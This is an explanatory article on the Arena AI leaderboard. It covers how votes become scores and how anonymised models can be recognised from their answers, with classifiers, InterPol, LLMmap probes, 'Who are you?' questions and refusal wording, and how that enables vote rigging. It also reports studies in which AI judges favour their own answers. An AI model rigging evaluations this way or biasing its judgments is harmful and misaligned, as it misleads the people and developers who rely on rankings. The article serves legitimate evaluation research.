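# Can anonymized AI models in public evaluations be identified, and can the results be gamed?

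## How blind comparison of AI models works and why it is done

Leaderboards rank AI models, such as chatbots and image generators, by quality. Many of them give every model the same fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. An arena is a public leaderboard site where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes to rank the models. The best-known of these sites is Arena, which started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena.

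The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people judge the answer and not the brand. This works only if voters can't identify the models by other means. Someone who recognises a model can vote for or against it regardless of what it wrote. If enough votes come in that way, the ranking stops measuring which answers people prefer.

### One battle, from prompt to reveal

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows both answers without naming the models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor can then vote or continue the conversation, and the same two hidden models answer every follow-up until the visitor votes. After the vote, the site shows both names and picks two new models for the next prompt. *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper that introduced the site, describes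 essentially the same procedure.

Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice or chat with a single one. Neither option affects the official ranking, which counts only votes cast while the models are still anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena draws the models for each battle at random, though not with perfectly even odds. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one publicly available model and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, though Arena makes some adjustments at its discretion. Voters therefore can't request a particular model in a battle that counts. They have to keep starting battles until it appears, and then recognize it. A public model enters the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes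 and usually more.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method assumes that each AI model has a single strength, a positive number s, and that its chance of winning a battle is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three battles out of four. The published score R is a logarithm of the strength, on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

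R = 1000 + 400 × log10(s)

Arena describes the multiplication by 400 and the added 1,000 as purely cosmetic. They put the numbers in a familiar range and leave the predictions alone. Only the gap between two scores carries information, and substituting R into the first formula gives the win chance directly:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If a model has a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. The model's chance of winning is then 1/1.75, or about 57%. This is a real advantage, but a casual user might never notice it. A 400-point lead would mean ten wins for every loss.

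To find the strengths, a program runs a logistic regression on the recorded votes, which finds the set of scores that would have made those votes most probable. All the scores are calculated together from all the votes, so a vote on two models can change the score of a third. In chess, by contrast, a game usually changes only the ratings of the two people who played it.

Votes between two models can change the order of two others, as a made-up example shows. Suppose A and B have split 100 battles evenly, so their ratings are equal. C has won 60 of 100 battles against B, which puts it 70 points above B. D has won 58 of 100 against A, which puts it 56 points above A. C therefore leads D by 14 points, although the two have never been compared directly. Then ten more votes come in, all for A over B. A's record against B becomes 60 to 50, which puts A about 32 points above B. D is still 56 points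 above A, so it is now about 88 points above B and has overtaken C, which is still 70 points above B.

On a real leaderboard the effect is much weaker, because each model has been compared with many opponents and no single pairing counts for as much. But the effect doesn't disappear entirely, so someone trying to manipulate the ranking in favor of one model may gain something by voting on its rivals' opponents.

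Arena's regression reweights votes to correct for the uneven draw. Arena's open-source code also includes an extension of the statistical model that supports style control, which removes the effect of features such as length and formatting from the scores. Because every score has a margin of error, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions the model could plausibly hold.

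### What hiding the names is for

Blinding means hiding from the judge which model produced which answer. Arena says it does this for fairness. The concern is reasonable, because people have favourite companies and a famous name may make a mediocre answer look better than it is.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) tested labels that identified the writer only as an AI or a human, without naming a model. About 500 people rated pieces of advice, some written by a language model and some by humans. The researchers told roughly half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from a human. Advice labeled as human averaged 3.91 for quality and advice labeled as AI averaged 3.60, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Although the AI label lowered ratings, the same raters preferred the advice that the AI had actually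 written, by 4.05 to 3.46.

Most tests with actual model names have used AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade other models' answers. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The three models then judged the same 30 posts with no names, with the true names, and with two sets of swapped names. The effect of the names was clearest when Gemini judged its own posts. It picked them as the best 45% of the time when they had no label, 11% when they were labeled Gemini, and 51% when they were labeled Claude. Across the experiment, false names changed the share of "best" votes by up to 50 percentage points, while ratings for qualities such as coherence changed by at most 12 points.

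Those shifts are very large, but they come from only ten titles, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Their cause is also unclear. The name "Claude" might raise a score because the judge associates it with good writing, or because the judge favours whatever it takes to be its own work.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of claimed authorship from that of reputation by leaving out model names. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, rather than writing prose, and then graded the selections on a seven-point scale. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with others it had rated about equally, and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Selections labelled "own" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "other" about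 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges favored the "own" label. So a claim about authorship can shift a grade by about 0.4 points even when no model is named.

A larger and more recent experiment, reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered medical questions that practising physicians had asked, and then each model ranked the eight answers from first to eighth. The researchers measured a model's bias towards its own answer by subtracting the rank it gave that answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is two positions. On 200 questions, the researchers ran the ranking once without names and once with the true names. The average bias was 1.24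 positions without names and 1.15 with them, so showing the names reduced it very slightly.

This does not necessarily contradict Saraf and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. Ansari and colleagues only compare a model's own judge with the rest, so their measure would not detect a prestigious name that helped an answer equally with all eight judges. They also used no false names. Newer models may be less influenced by names than those of 2025, but the two designs differ too much to settle that.

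The 1.24 figure matters more for arenas. All eight judges favoured their own answers with the names hidden, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own almost three positions higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues think the judges were responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning, which blinding leaves visible. The experiment by Chae and colleagues fits that explanation. It had no prose to judge and no labels, and favouritism disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring grades in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

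None of these experiments showed model names to human voters, which is the situation Arena's rule is meant for. But labels changed ratings in three of the four, among people as well as AI judges, and hiding the names has almost no downside, so the case for blinding seems solid. How well blinding works depends on how easily a model can be identified from its answers.

### What "anonymous" can mean

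De-anonymization means identifying which model produced an answer when the model's name is hidden. How hard this is depends on the type of anonymity, and people use "anonymity" for at least three different situations.

Most models in a battle are already public, and the site hides only their names until the vote. Anyone can use such a model elsewhere, collect as many of its answers as they like and compare them with those in the battle. After each vote, the site reveals the names, which gives the voter two more labeled answers for comparison.

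An unreleased model is harder to identify. Developers send these models to Arena for testing before launch, each under its own code name. Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, which appeared as "summit", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which appeared as "Nano Banana". After voting, users see only the code name. A voter can learn to recognise "summit" but has no public version to compare it with, and can at best guess the company from a resemblance to its earlier models. Arena keeps the model in its comparisons until the score stabilises or the developer withdraws it, then reports the result to the developer privately. If the model is later released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has received enough new votes. A developer may test several variants privately before choosing one to release.

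Contests often identify entries by number. The organisers know who submitted entry 17, but the judges see only the number. If it stays the same throughout, a judge can link all of an entry's answers without knowing who made it. An entrant can also tell a friendly judge their number, and the judge can then recognise the entry without analysing its style.

Most published experiments test public models with their names withheld. A method that identifies a well-known model nine times in ten may be useless for a model that appears only under a code name, because it needs examples known to come from the model it is meant to identify.

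### How big Arena is, and why rank matters

On November 22, 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, another version of Gemini 4. The top 15 models were within 34 points of each other. By the formula above, the leader should beat the runner-up in 51% of their battles and the fifteenth-place model in 55%. With differences that small, even a small error in the scores could reorder the top of the table.

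Arena says it attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's income comes from a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with its users, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. The service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena also shares some feedback from visitors to its free site with the companies that build the models, according to its *How It Works*.

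A high rank is worth money to those companies. The Next Web (2026) reported in January that AI labs and software developers consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. TechCrunch reported in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* that the site influences funding, launches and publicity. A company choosing a model to build on may well start from the top of the list, where a few points separate first place from fifth.

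## Experiments: telling models apart by the style of their answers

Researchers measure how recognisable a model's answers are by training a program on answers from known models, then testing whether it can identify which model wrote answers it hasn't seen. These programs nearly always beat guessing. Their accuracy ranges from below 60% to 100%, depending on how similar the candidate models are, whether the program was trained on the same prompt, and whether it has to spot one particular model or name any of them.

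### Counting words

The simplest method ignores grammar, word order and meaning. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in an answer and works from those counts alone. To learn which words matter, it uses logistic regression, the same kind of calculation that turns Arena's votes into scores. The regression gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in the target model's answers and negative if it is more common in those of other models. For a new answer, the program multiplies each word's weight by its count and adds everything up to get a total, z. The estimated probability that the answer came from the target is then

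P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that "certainly" has a weight of 1.5, "overall" 0.8 and "based" −1.1. An answer with one "certainly", two uses of "overall" and one "based" has a total of 1.5 + 1.6 − 1.1 = 2.0, which gives a probability of 88%. A real classifier does the same with its whole vocabulary.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried this on 22 models from the 2024 Arena leaderboard, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Several of Arena's developers were co-authors. The team took 200 prompts from each of eight categories, such as English chat, Chinese chat, coding and mathematics, and collected 50 answers per model to every prompt. For each combination of prompt and target model, they took the target's 50 answers and 50 from a mix of the other models, trained a separate classifier on 80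 of these, and tested it on the other 20.

On English chat prompts, the classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models the paper lists individually, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the answer's length in words, they were right 67% to 78% of the time. TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears but gives more weight to rare words, did slightly worse than plain counts. Accuracy was highest on mathematics, coding and non-English prompts, at above 95% for most models.

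To use this on Arena, a person would type one of the prepared prompts in each battle and run the matching classifier on both answers. Huang and colleagues estimate that collecting 50 answers from each of 30 models to prepare each prompt costs at most $2.20.

### Which habits give a model away

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the patterns behind these differences. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a neural network on 10,000 per model to identify which model wrote an answer. The network identified the correct model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

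The researchers then removed or scrambled parts of the answers and trained the classifier again to see how much accuracy was left:

| What the classifier had to work with | Correct, out of five models |
|---|---|
| The full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder instead of the text | 73.1% |
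| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in the choice of words, which is why simply counting them works. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the others. Given only the first word or word fragment of an answer, the classifier was right about half the time. Formatting also helps, since GPT-4o often used headers and put key points in bold, while Claude mostly used plain lists.

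Those phrases come from 2024 models, and a manipulator would have to learn the habits of each new generation, but newer models can also be told apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. A logistic regression on words and short strings of letters identified the right model 80% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When the researchers cut the beginning and end of every answer and removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emoji, accuracy fell to 68%, still far above chance.

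Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues identified which of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had written an answer with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues compared Llama models two at a time and used word patterns to identify the right one in only 59% to 69% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Developers often have several versions of a model on Arena at once, so someone who wants to promote one version could easily vote for another by mistake.

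### Naming one model out of 25

Five or eight candidates are far fewer than the hundreds on Arena. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used up to 25 models, most of them small open ones such as Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B. They trained a neural network on each model's answers to 4,000 questions from Reddit or Quora. They first deleted headers, bold type and list markers from the answers so that the network would depend less on formatting.

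On questions it had not trained on, the network identified the right model 79% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing. The right model was among its top five candidates 97% of the time. Halving the number of training questions lowered the 79% figure by only about two percentage points.

All of those answers came from outside Arena. The site might run its models with different settings, so Min and colleagues also tested some answers from Arena itself. They put 30 new questions from each source to Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B, and the classifier identified the model behind 161 of the 180 answers (89%). A classifier trained elsewhere can evidently work on answers from the site too. The test was small, though, and the 89% is not comparable with the 79% because it covers only three of the 25 models. The researchers also collected the Arena answers in side-by-side mode, where the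 user picks the models, rather than in anonymous battles.

The Reddit questions may have made the task easier because they all ended with a request to explain the topic "like I'm five", which seems to bring out strong mannerisms. For example, Llama 3 began its answer to a question about motor racing with "OH BOY, LET ME TELL YOU ABOUT NASCAR!"

### InterPol: training on near-copies

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, built a stronger detector, designed for cases where word counts fail because two models write alike. It looks for one target model at a time. Its main trick is to manufacture answers that resemble the target's but aren't quite right, and to train on those. The procedure runs as follows:

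1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the target and 11 other models. Cho and Kim used 1,400 prompts from each of two sources: real conversations on Arena, and Alpaca, a public set of machine-written instructions. They trained on 1,000 prompts from each source and tested on 200.
2. For each prompt, find the answer from another model that is closest in meaning to the target's. This is a "hard negative", a wrong answer that is easy to mistake for the right one.
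3. Make a copy model by training a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, to imitate the target's answers.
4. Blend the copy with the original Phi-4-mini. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the blend takes a weighted average of the two sets: (1 − α) × original + α × copy. At α = 0 the result is plain Phi-4-mini, and at α = 1 it is the full imitation. Cho and Kim started halfway, at 0.5.
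5. Train the detector on triplets, each with a real answer from the target, one from the blended model and the hard negative. The detector is itself a small language model that gives every answer a score. Training pushes it to score the target's answer highest, the blend's second and the other model's lowest.
6. Raise α to 0.75, so that the imitations get closer to the target, and train again.

Step 5 uses the same mathematics as Arena's ranking. For any two answers in a triplet, the formula for P above gives the probability that the first should rank above the second, with z as the difference between the detector's scores for them. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the target's answer scores two points higher than the other answer, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the penalty is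 2.13. When the detector still scores the hard negative above the target, training uses only that pair and adds the blend later.

In the main test, the detector scores two answers to a new prompt, one from the target and one from another model, and picks the higher-scoring one. The table compares the detector with word counts. It also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random answer from the target scores higher than a random answer from another model. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

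| Target model | Prompts | Word counts, correct | InterPol, correct | Word counts, AUROC | InterPol, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Arena | 70.9% | 90.8% | 0.772 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | Alpaca | 63.1% | 88.7% | 0.692 | 0.875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arena | 88.7% | 100.0% | 0.948 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alpaca | 79.8% | 94.6% | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Arena | 85.1% | 94.6% | 0.929 | 0.976 |
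| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alpaca | 76.7% | 98.2% | 0.861 | 0.954 |

InterPol is better than word counts throughout, but the percentages probably exaggerate its lead. Word counts have an AUROC of 0.948 for Gemini on Arena prompts, so they should pick the right answer from a pair about 95% of the time, yet the table lists only 88.7%. The same mismatch appears in every row. Cho and Kim may have tested InterPol on pairs of answers but word counts on single answers, which is harder. In the paper's scores against individual rivals, InterPol's results come in steps of half a percentage point, as they would for 200 pairs, while those for word counts come in quarter-point steps, as they would for 400 single answers. If the tests did differ in this way, AUROC is the fairer comparison. By that measure, InterPol is far ahead for GPT-4o and modestly ahead for the other two on Arena prompts.

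The extra training steps also matter less than the headline result suggests. On Arena prompts, a detector trained only on pairs of target answers and hard negatives averaged 86.3%. Adding the triplets raised the average to 91.4%, and the remaining refinements raised it to 95.1%. The additional computing costs about $1 per target model.

InterPol had mixed results telling apart models from the same family. It distinguished Gemini 2.5 Pro from Gemini 2.5 Flash every time and Claude Sonnet 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91.5% of the time, but GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini only 74% of the time. Gemma 2 27B, an ordinary language model given a few labelled examples, got 87% on that last pair, so the answers contained identifying differences that InterPol missed.

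Cho and Kim also tested the three targets against each other and five models with similar Arena ratings, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. Accuracy fell to 80.6% for Gemini, and to 58% against GLM-4.6, but rose to 94.9% for GPT-4o and 98.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, even though they describe this as a much harder test. Two models can be about equally popular and still write very differently. A rival is hard to rule out when its style is similar to the target's, and some of the most similar rivals were in the original set. GPT-4o's answers were as hard to tell from those of Qwen2.5 3B, a tiny model, as from those of GPT-4o mini.

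The detector mostly picked up how the answers were written. Because the targets were among the strongest models in the test, Cho and Kim checked whether it was relying on answer quality instead. They removed the prompt, which makes it hard to judge whether an answer is any good. Accuracy on Arena prompts fell from 90.8% to 87.9% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 98.9% for Gemini, but rose from 94.6% to 98.1% for Claude. The method also worked on GPT-5, a newer target, with 96% accuracy.

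Detectors were less accurate on models missing from their training data. Cho and Kim trained detectors on the similarly rated rivals only, then tested them on nine others. Average accuracy was 92.9% for the familiar rivals and 85.4% for the new ones. Arena often adds models, so a manipulator would have to keep retraining.

### Why the accuracy figures disagree

Classifiers using word counts scored 92% to 96% on English prompts in Huang and colleagues' study and 63% to 89% in Cho and Kim's. The studies tested different models, but the gap is probably mainly due to the prompts. Huang and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on answers to a single prompt, so the topic stayed the same and nearly all differences in wording came from the models. The classifier had also seen dozens of answers to that exact prompt, and a model tends to repeat itself. Sun and colleagues measured the word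 overlap between two answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.66 for answers from the same model and 0.50 for answers from different models.

Cho and Kim tested their classifier on new prompts, so it had to recognize each model's habits across different topics. This is difficult because an answer about tax law and an answer about pasta differ in hundreds of words that reveal nothing about the model. Modarres and colleagues measured how much the topic interferes. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier using those lists was right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84% when they subtracted from each list the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt, which removes most of the topic's effect.

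Manipulators choose their own prompts, so they can make the task easier by using ones they have prepared. But they then have to keep reusing those prompts, which a site can detect. Accuracy on new prompts better indicates what someone could do while passing for an ordinary visitor.

The tests also set different tasks. Picking the target's answer out of a pair is the easiest, because the detector only has to score it higher than the other answer, and any effect the prompt has on both scores cancels out. Judging a single answer is harder because the detector needs a fixed cut-off that works for every topic. Naming the source from a list is harder still, because the right model has to score higher than every other candidate. In the Qwen2.5 test by Sun and colleagues, the classifier was right 63% to 86% of the time when choosing between two model sizes and 60% of the time when choosing among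 all four.

Detecting a target model in an anonymous battle is harder than in the pair test, because the target usually isn't there. Suppose an arena has 100 equally likely models and a detector judges each answer correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 battles, the target appears about 20 times and the detector catches it about 19 times. The detector also raises a false alarm in about 96 of the other 980 battles, because each has two answers it could misjudge. Roughly five out of six alarms are therefore false. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more real appearances. The mistaken votes would be spread over many models, so they would harm the manipulator less than their number suggests. But InterPol's 95% applies to battles already known to include the target, so it is a poor guide to how many of a manipulator's votes would go to the right model.

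### Naming the developer without any training

All of these detectors needed labelled answers from the models they were meant to identify. The newest general-purpose models can identify some models' developers without them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked which AI had written it, without a list of candidates, examples or web access. The texts were short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

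For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The models usually misidentified Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models as GPT. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, which means training one model on another's output. An earlier experiment makes this plausible. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5% of the time before this training, but only 59.8% of the time afterwards.

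Knowing the developer is less informative than knowing the model. In November 2026, two versions of Gemini 4 held the top two places on Arena, and a voter who recognised only "Google" couldn't reliably help one of them against the other. But knowing the developer would be enough for someone who wanted to help or hurt a whole company. Identifying the developer this way also requires much less preparation, because a voter could paste an answer into a chatbot and ask which company's model wrote it. However, stories and news articles are not typical Arena answers, and short replies to practical questions may contain fewer clues.

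Recognising the developer could matter most for unreleased models under code names, because a trained classifier will assign their answers to some other model on its list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 83% of its answers to ChatGPT. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods also often become much less accurate on later versions of a model family and on unfamiliar kinds of text. A general-purpose model that knows a company's style might still recognise that style in an unreleased model, but Desai and colleagues did not test code-named models.

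### Do AI judges recognise their own answers?

Arena's voters are people, but many other evaluations use AI judges, and a manipulator could have an AI model cast votes. In the medical-question experiment by Ansari and colleagues, the judges favoured their own unnamed answers, but the experiment did not establish whether the judges had recognised those answers as their own.

The idea that recognition causes the bias goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), they found that leading models both recognised and favoured their own texts, and that the bias was stronger where recognition was better. But a good model may also give its own answers high scores because they deserve them, an objection that *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both raise to studies that compare raw scores. *Beyond the Surface* therefore estimates the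 true quality of each answer separately and counts only the score above that estimate as bias.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the link between favouritism and recognition more directly. Nine open-weight judges graded outputs against a checklist and guessed whether they had written each one. The study measures favouritism as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that a judge favours its own work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own output and lower when it did not.

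That is good evidence that recognition and favouritism go together, but recognition may not cause the favouritism. The outputs a judge recognises as its own are probably its most typical ones, and they may also contain the mistakes it is least able to detect. A model that misreads a programming problem when writing code may well misread it again when grading that code.

Another explanation is that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text they find easy to predict, whether or not they recognise it. The evidence for this is weaker. In the checklist study, some favouritism remained when the researchers compared only highly predictable outputs. The ratio was 1.48 on the programming problems but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Chae and colleagues' experiment with prewritten sentences is also evidence against this explanation. Each model had its own pattern of choices,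 which should have been familiar to it as a judge, but this familiarity produced no significant favouritism once the researchers applied their controls.

The best current models can clearly recognise their own developer's style, given that Opus 5.5 scored 98% in the test by Desai and colleagues. It is less clear whether they use this ability when nobody asks who wrote the text. Desai and colleagues made one small check in a task where models rated how likely it was that AI had written a story. Both models in the comparison rated stories by GPT-6.1 Sol as more likely to be AI-written than stories by Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers conclude that recognising their own writing had minimal effect. But detecting AI text is a different task from grading quality, and a judge has more reason to be biased when it is choosing a winner.

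## Experiments: telling models apart with chosen questions and hidden marks

A voter can replace ordinary requests with questions designed to bring out the differences between models. The simplest question to ask each model is "Who are you?"

### Asking a model its name

Huang and colleagues tried five wordings of this question in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, with 1,000 queries for each. They counted an answer as a hit if it named the model or its developer. The table gives the lowest and highest hit rates among the seven models they list.

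| Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | 91.8% (Qwen2 72B) | 100% (Gemma 2 27B) |
| "Which model are you?" | 31.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| "What is your model name?" | 45.5% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 100% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini) |
| "How should I refer to you as an AI?" | 0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| "How would you define your role or identity as an AI?" | 0% (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B) | 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

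"Who are you?" worked on every model, and an audit of Arena later relied on it. How well the other wordings worked depended heavily on the model.

Even when a model correctly says what it is, it usually gives only its family, such as "Llama", and not its version. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found only one model, Mistral 7B v0.1, that correctly gave its exact version. Arena also discards votes from battles in which an answer names a model, so asking models to identify themselves is of limited use there.

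Another weakness of the hit rates is that they don't show how often other models give the same name, which happens quite often. The rates must come only from the target's own answers, since a test that included other models' answers could hardly produce a score of 0%. Pasquini and colleagues list 14 models that claimed to be something else. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B named Google's DeepMind. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once when questioned in several ways, and five of those 11 named OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questioning, found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

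When a model names the wrong developer, the usual explanation is distillation, or training on text written by another company's model, which includes sentences such as "I was developed by OpenAI". For example, Pasquini and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly named Meta as its developer, but a version trained further on medical data named OpenAI. A model's name can also come from its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives it before the conversation starts.

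A few false claims can make this method much less reliable. If 10% of the models on an arena were from OpenAI and always identified themselves as OpenAI models, and 5% of the other models did the same, nearly a third of those identifications would be false.

But a wrong answer can still identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini's answer identified it as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium's answer correctly identified it as Phi, so the mistake distinguishes the two. Google's Gemma models refused questions about their development with a sentence that no other model used. Someone who has collected such answers in advance can compare an anonymous model's answers with them, whether or not they are true.

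### LLMmap: matching the answers to eight questions

Pasquini and colleagues built a tool on this principle called LLMmap, which puts eight short questions to an unknown model and compares its answers with those of known models. Two questions are about the model's identity, two are about its training data, including the cutoff date, and two are about settled facts such as climate change. The other two are a request for bomb-making instructions and a greeting in a mixture of languages.

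The team chose these questions from a pool of about 50. A good question had to draw different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings. A search program started with no questions and repeatedly added whichever one raised accuracy most. This favours questions that complement each other, so one that is weak by itself can still be chosen.

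An existing language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses the eight lists to identify the model that gave the answers. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 42 models, each with 75 combinations of system prompt and settings, and tested it on combinations that shared no system prompts or settings with the training ones. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time, versus about 2% for guessing. With only the first three questions, its accuracy was 90%. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama 3 70B, which the network often confused with a model another company had derived from it.

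Special questions weren't essential for identifying models, though they reduced the number of requests needed. With random everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, the researchers still reached about 90% accuracy, but needed up to 30 requests. This agrees with the experiments on ordinary answers, where style alone was often enough.

On Arena, a voter could ask all eight questions in one battle, because the same two models keep answering until the vote. The models would then see the earlier questions and answers, whereas LLMmap treats each question as the start of a new conversation. The two identity questions could also prompt answers that get the vote discarded.

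LLMmap also has a version for models outside its training set. It reduces a model's eight answers to a signature, a list of 384 numbers, and looks for the closest match in a database. Adding a model to the database requires no retraining. Accuracy was 81% for models the network had not trained on. A voter could therefore store an unreleased model's signature under its code name and look for it in later battles, without knowing who made the model.

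The signatures are less reliable for identifying which model another was derived from. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to match 22 derived models to their source models, and LLMmap's top match was correct for five.

### What refusals give away

The request for bomb-making instructions is useful because almost every model refuses it, and developers train their models to refuse in different ways. Pasquini and colleagues compare refusals to error messages, which can reveal the software that produced them. Refusals are also stable, since a system prompt that turns a model into a fitness coach doesn't usually change how it responds to a dangerous request.

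Some older models usually refused requests with the same sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B also had a set phrase, "I can't fulfill that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to explain their refusals, so a single sentence is weaker evidence of which model wrote it.

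Developers also differ in which requests their models refuse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright much more often than the other models. OpenAI's models were more likely to answer chemistry questions with a one-line refusal. Claude Opus 4 refused far more of the biology questions, because Anthropic runs a separate program that screens for them. A voter could therefore get clues to a model's identity from whether it refuses a borderline question, as well as from the words it uses.

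*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) studied how 60 models behaved when a user kept pushing them. How they refused differed by developer, but the pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled several scenes that called for a refusal. Other habits, such as warning the user or offering an alternative, were visible across all nine scenes. Huang and colleagues got better results from harmful requests, which were among the prompts that best identified models in their word-count experiment, though each classifier there handled only one request.

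Refusals probably make up only a small part of the signature LLMmap uses to recognise a model. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with five modified versions, including one trained to stop refusing. That version's signature was the closest to the original's, because it still answered the other questions in much the same way.

Safety questions are also the easiest to notice. In a later paper discussed below, Li, Zhang and Meng ran LLMmap's eight questions through two commercial-style filters. One flagged three questions as attempts to override a model's instructions, and the other flagged four as attempts to get around its safety training.

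### Knowledge cutoffs

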